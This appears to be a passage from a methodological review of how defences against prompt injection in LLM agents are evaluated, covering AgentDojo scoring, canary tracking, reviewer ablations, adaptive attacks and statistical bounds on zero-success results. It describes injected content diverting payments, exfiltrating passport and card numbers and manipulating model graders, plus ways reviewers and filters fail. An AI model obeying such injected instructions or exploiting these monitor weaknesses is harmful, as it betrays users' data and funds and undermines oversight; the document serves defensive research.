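*NOMOS* (2026) shows that harmful actions can get through even when enforcement works. Its system turns written policies into code that checks every tool call. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, about 45% of attacks succeeded without the system, and with it, none of the calls that the benchmark counts as malicious ran. But injections still diverted payments to other payees the user already knew, which the benchmark didn't count. In another set of tasks, an agent e-mailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named in the request, which the written policy didn't forbid.

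A stricter policy could have protected the passport number. The payments are harder to protect, because the right payee depends on the contents of the genuine bill. Garby and colleagues found the same limit in their own agent, which was attacked in 1,296 runs and failed in two. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The attack failed when the researchers stopped the agent from treating any file's contents as trusted, but then the agent couldn't make genuine payments from files either. SIEVE's adjudicator failed in the same way on the forged calendar event.

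False content may do harm without leading to a forbidden action. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that controlling actions doesn't stop a poisoned document from producing a misleading summary. Permission limits wouldn't have stopped Wang and Mannby's forged records either.

Xiang and colleagues accept that some security decisions need a model, but want it to see only narrow, structured information so that an attacker has little chance to mislead it. This could work for judging a proposed change of plan. It is less suitable for judging whether a report is true, because the reviewer has to read the report and preferably its source. Kaer's output check restricts what the reviewer can answer instead of what it reads. An attacker who misleads that reviewer can get a bad result accepted or a good one rejected, but can't use the reviewer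 to send the planner new instructions.

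## How review steps are tested

Mallick and colleagues ran the same system on the same attacks with and without Kaer's output check, so they could credit the check with lowering the attack success rate (ASR). Many tests of review steps lack this comparison, or count successes in a way that undermines it.

### Crediting a result to the reviewer

An ablation that removes the reviewer also removes the rewrites it asks for, so the effect of the review itself is hard to isolate. In the coding teams of Bowers and colleagues, a rewrite could remove the attacker's function even if no agent had noticed it. Using a reviewer that rejects work at random, but just as often, would show how much of the benefit comes from rewriting alone.

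A test of a review step must count successful attacks without relying on the reviewer's verdict. *PlanFlip* instead counted an attack as successful when the critic flagged it. The test must also include harmless tasks, to reveal false alarms, and record the extra calls and time the reviewer adds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the attack success rate from 10% to 5%, a tester needs about 435 attacks with the reviewer and 435 without it.

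Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) come close to this design in *Indirect Prompt Injections*. They tested two checks between an agent and its tools. The Minimizer removes data that a tool call doesn't need, and the Sanitizer rewrites each tool result to remove suspected injections before the agent reads it. Both are models that alter content instead of approving or rejecting it, but a reviewer could be tested the same way. The table gives their results for GPT-4o on AgentDojo.

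| Checks in place | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Minimizer | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
| Both | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0% |

Testing each check alone shows that the Minimizer added nothing to the Sanitizer's protection against these attacks and lowered utility by about 16 percentage points. If the two had only been tested together, both would have seemed to contribute to the attack success rate of zero.

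The Sanitizer seems to reduce performance, though the drop from 83.0% to 74.1% is within the margins of error. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks that got worse in at least two of three runs, and attributed two to the Sanitizer's deletions and seven to the agent's own mistakes. This may understate the Sanitizer's effect, because its presence may have led the agent to make more mistakes.

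The Sanitizer used 2.67 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. Bhagwatkar and colleagues compare its running time with that of CaMeL, which took 2.5 times as long. This comparison helps readers choose between the two defences, but it doesn't measure how much time the Sanitizer adds to the undefended agent.

### Scoring by the final state

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses programs rather than a model to judge whether an attack worked, because an injection strong enough to hijack the agent might also hijack a model that was scoring it. The agent works in simulated accounts for office work, banking, travel and team messaging, which it reads and changes through its tools. Each of the 97 user tasks has a short program that checks whether the agent did the job by inspecting its answer and the stored data before and after the run. Each attacker's goal has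 a similar program, which might check whether money reached the attacker's account.

AgentDojo reports utility without an attack, utility under attack and the attack success rate (ASR). As *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains, it also runs each of the attacker's tasks as an ordinary request to check whether the agent can do it, because an incapable agent can look secure. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried to follow the injected instructions.

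A program can still check for the wrong thing. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found AgentDojo tasks in which the injection replaced information the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill, so even an agent that ignored the attack would fail. Another task counted as failed unless the recipient got exactly one new message. Fixing such faults raised an undefended GPT-4o agent's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%. Agent Security Bench added the attacker's tool to the agent's selection and counted any use of it as a successful attack. When the agent could choose its own tools, the ASR fell from 73.6% to 9.3%.

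Scoring by the final state also misjudges partly completed attacks. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentArmor*, give the example of an attacker who wants all of a user's unread e-mail. If the agent forwards every message except one, AgentDojo's method counts the attack as a failure, although the attacker has nearly all of the e-mail. A reviewer that blocked only the last step of such an attack would get full credit for stopping it.

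AgentArmor's evaluation uses four grades. The attack may have had no effect, led to some of the attacker's intended actions, led to all of them but with wrong details, or succeeded completely. A model assigns the grade after reading the user's request, the injected text and the agent's actions. Its instructions warn it not to obey the injected text, but using a model still brings back the risk that Debenedetti and colleagues wanted to avoid, which is that the injected text could manipulate the grader. It seems safer to calculate the attack success rate (ASR) with a program and use a model's grades only to find partial successes, with a person checking a sample. A tester who counts partial successes in the ASR also has to say so, because counting them can change the rate considerably for the same runs.

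AgentArmor, which traces each tool call back to the text that led to it, shows why utility under attack should be reported separately. It ends the whole run when it finds an attack. The paper's reported utility loss of about 1 percentage point applies to runs without an attack. With GPT-4o, the protected agent completed 72% of tasks in runs without an attack, but 48% under attack.

### Finding the agent that stopped the attack

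The final state also doesn't show which agent prevented the harm. Suppose one agent reads a web page and writes a summary to shared memory, and another reads the summary and sends a report. If an instruction planted in the page has no effect, the first agent may have left it out of the summary, or the second may have read it and refused to follow it.

Haochuan Kevin Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, separates these cases by putting a unique string of characters, the canary, in each injection. Software searches every tool call and result for the string and records how far it gets:

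- **Exposed:** the string appears in something a tool returned.
- **Persisted:** the first agent writes it to memory.
- **Relayed:** the second agent reads it from memory.
- **Executed:** it appears in an outgoing tool call, such as a report to the attacker's address.

If the string is exposed but doesn't persist, the first agent removed it, and if it is relayed but not executed, the second agent resisted it. The table gives the results when both agents ran on the same model with no defence.

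| Model | Runs | Exposed | Persisted | Relayed | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 100% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first agent provided all the protection, since the attack succeeded in all 19 runs in which the string reached the second agent. The zero success rates for the Claude models don't show that Claude resists instructions it finds in memory, because no injected instructions reached memory in those runs.

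In a small follow-up, Wang planted instructions in PDF files and swapped which model wrote the summary and which read it. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the summary and Claude Haiku read it, the attack succeeded in two of three runs. When the roles were reversed, it failed in all three. Wang suggests, as a hypothesis, that Claude filters what it writes but not what it reads. With three runs each, a difference this large would arise by chance about 40% of the time.

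The stage results in the table above come from only 76 of the study's 950 runs, so they are less firm than the total makes them look. The other runs include 256 with no attack and many with other kinds of attack. For the two Claude models together, the result of zero in 40 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

The method also checks only whether an agent copies the string. If an agent passed on the instruction in other words, or carried it out without copying the string, the test would record a failed attack. If an agent quoted the string while refusing the instruction, the test would record a successful one. Wang checked 22 successful attacks by hand and found no false successes, although the published results list 49 successful attacks.

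For a review step, this kind of tracking can supply the second factor in the two-factor formula. If the attacker's content appears in the coding agent's work in 40 of 100 runs and in the released code in four, the reviewer let through four of the 40, or 10%. The final ASR would also be 4% if the coding agent had been fooled only four times and the reviewer had approved all four. In Sidot's pipeline, such tracking could have shown how often the reviewers passed code that the developer agent had already made harmless.

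Tracking also shows when an attack never reaches the check being tested. One of Wang's defences scans what agents write to memory, so it couldn't catch text that the attacker had put there before the run began. The route the injection takes affects the result even without a defence. DeepSeek Chat failed in all eight runs when the injection came in a tool result, but in none of the 24 runs when it was already in memory. Testing only one route would have made the model look either always vulnerable or completely safe.

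### A perfect score on a fixed list

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2025) tested two arrangements in *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks*. In one, a coordinator classifies the user's request before the main model receives it. In the other, a guard agent checks the main model's answer before the user sees it. They report an attack success rate of 0% across 400 attack instances. The main models were ChatGLM-6B and Llama 2 13B, which date from 2022 and 2023.

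The 400 instances come from 55 attacks, and half are undefended runs used for comparison. Of the 200 defended runs, 100 tested a simple rule-based filter, which leaves 50 for each of the two pipelines.

| Defence | Undefended attacks that succeeded | Defended attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based filter | 30 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Coordinator | 10 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Guard agent | 15 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

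Without the two pipelines, only about 25 of the attacks they faced would have succeeded. The filter did just as well as the pipelines, but its patterns came from the same collection as the attacks. Because a list of known phrases can pass this test perfectly, the test can't show that the agents add anything.

Hossain and colleagues write that the pipelines preserved normal function but give no figures for harmless requests. A system that refused every request would also have scored 0%. The attacks were all in the user's own input to a question-answering system, so the result is little evidence about content planted in files or web pages. The age of the models also makes the result harder to apply today. Newer models resist many simple attacks, but they also have tools that let a successful attack do more damage. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that someone could design attacks to evade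 their pipelines.

### Attackers who adapt

In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and can learn from failed attempts. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get a model to break its own rules) this way. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work: optimisation using the model's internals, reinforcement learning, automated search, or human attackers, including more than 500 participants in an online competition. The automated methods generated attacks in rounds, scoring the results of each round to improve the next.

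The original evaluations reported an attack success rate (ASR) near zero for most of the defences, but under the adaptive attacks the ASR was above 90% for most of the defences tested. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power because they were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Their results therefore apply to determined attackers with plenty of resources, and a defence that fails this test may still stop less persistent ones.

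An attack developed for adaptive testing may work only on the tasks used to develop it. CAISI guarded against this by developing attacks on a random subset of AgentDojo's office tasks and testing them on the rest. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against a 2024 Claude model, while the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments.

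Another pitfall is that adaptive attackers usually get more attempts. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked their Sanitizer in three stages on AgentDojo's messaging tasks, moving to the next stage only if the previous one had failed. AgentDojo's own attack never succeeded. A set of more deceptive templates succeeded in 12.5% of cases, and an attacker that knew the defence and revised its text over ten rounds succeeded in another 17.5%, for a total of 30%. The ASR for PromptArmor, a rival defence, was 75.5%, compared with a published 0.47%. The rise from zero to 30% usefully corrects the paper's own talk of perfect security, but some of it may come from the number of tries and not from better attacks. Repeating the original attack equally often would have separated the two. An ablation of a reviewer needs to give the attacker the same number of tries, and a chance to adapt, both with and without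 the reviewer.

Testing a defence against thousands of attacks can also mislead, because many of them may be variations of the same few. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used two automated tools to collect successful attacks, then trained a small model to resist them. Against new attacks, the model failed on 19 of 40 tasks when trained on 7,132 attacks, but on only 11 when trained on 4,282. The test was small, but the same pattern appeared in three of four setups. The researchers suspect that the tools kept rewording a few tricks that worked.

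The same researchers also trained agents to review their own actions by checking, before each one, whether it serves the user's request. Ready-made attacks on AgentDojo then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers that rewrote their text about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the researchers had picked those tasks for being easy to attack.

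Public competitions allow many people to devise attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on one in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, so none is immune, but with so many attempts we can't infer much from this about how often attacks work. The models also differed sharply, which is more useful to know when choosing one.

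### Two systems with the same zero

Two systems with the same attack success rate (ASR) under adaptive attack may still not be equally reliable. *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) compares two pairs of defences for an agent running on DeepSeek. The code-based pair lets a risky tool run only if the platform has recorded the user's confirmation, and checks the call's details against fixed rules. The other pair tells the model to ignore commands in outside content and adds a keyword filter.

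| Test | Defence | ASR | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin's own scenarios | None | 33.3% | 100% |
| Yin's own scenarios | Confirmation and rules | 0% | 100% |
| Yin's own scenarios | Instructions and keywords | 0% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, banking | None | 4.3% | 86.6% |
| AgentDojo, banking | Confirmation and rules | 0.5% | 79.7% |
| AgentDojo, banking | Instructions and keywords | 1.9% | 87.7% |

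The two zero results have different causes. With the code-based defences, the model proposed the attacker's action about half the time, and the code blocked it because there was no confirmation. With the instructions and keywords, the model proposed the action 23% of the time but mostly left out details such as the recipient, so nothing could run. This second protection depends on how one model responds to one set of instructions, so it could fail with a different model or a better attack.

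Yin tested each defence alone with an adaptive attack, rewriting the attack after every failure over seven rounds. The attack success rate rose to 83% against the keyword filter but stayed at zero against both the confirmation check and the instructions. Yin could tell those two defences apart only by recording what the model proposed and what stopped it.

Yin's conclusion that code-based checks guarantee zero successful attacks holds only for the actions the code covers. The checks failed three times on AgentDojo's banking tasks, each time on a password change, which has no recipient for the rules to check. On AgentDojo's other three sets of tasks, they had no clear advantage over no defence. Even on banking, the difference between the two pairs, three successful attacks against 11 in 576 attempts, narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). The instructions also blocked every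 legitimate task in Yin's scenarios but almost none in AgentDojo, so how much they interfere with legitimate tasks depends heavily on the test.

Yin's audit of the banking runs also found 11 attacks that AgentDojo's programs had missed, in which the agent directed transfers to the attacker's account. An independent reviewer confirmed all 11. When success rates are this low, a few missed attacks can change the comparison between defences.

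An LLM reviewer is more like the instructions than the confirmation check, because its verdict also depends on how a model responds to text. If no attacks get past such a reviewer in a test, that result applies only to the attacks tested.

### Counting attempts

How much a zero can prove depends on the number of independent attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. For 720 attempts,

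(1 − p)⁷²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/720) ≈ 0.0042

If the true success rate were above about 0.4%, 720 failures in a row would be unlikely. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same threshold.

The 720 attempts in Anthropic's commissioned test of auto mode, none of which succeeded, were ten tries at each of 72 scenarios. If a model recognises a particular trick once, it will probably recognise it again. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two tries at the same scenario. The 720 attempts are then worth roughly

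720 / (1 + 9ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0, the bound stays at 0.4%. If ρ is 0.5, the attempts are worth about 131 and the bound is 2.3%. If ρ is 1, the repeats add nothing, and 72 scenarios give a bound of 4.1%, ten times the original figure. A test with no successes offers no way to estimate ρ. The bound also applies only to attacks drawn from the same source as the 72 scenarios, and an attacker who searches for a weakness isn't drawing from that source.

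Repetition matters on the attacker's side too. If every attempt has an independent 4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.04)²⁰ = 1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.56

An ASR of 4% thus becomes 56% for an attacker who can try 20 times. Limiting the attacker to three tries would hold it to about 12%. This supports ending a session after a few refusals, though an attacker who can start new sessions gets around the limit.

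This calculation also assumes that attempts are independent. If one scenario in 25 always works and the others never do, trying each scenario 20 times leaves the rate at 4%. CAISI's repeated attacks fell between these extremes. The average success rate of its five attacks rose from 57% on a single try to 80% within 25 tries. If each attack had a 57% chance on every try, almost all would have succeeded within 25, so at least one must have had a much lower chance than the rest. Publishing the number of successes for each scenario, as well as the average, would let readers work out what a persistent attacker could achieve.
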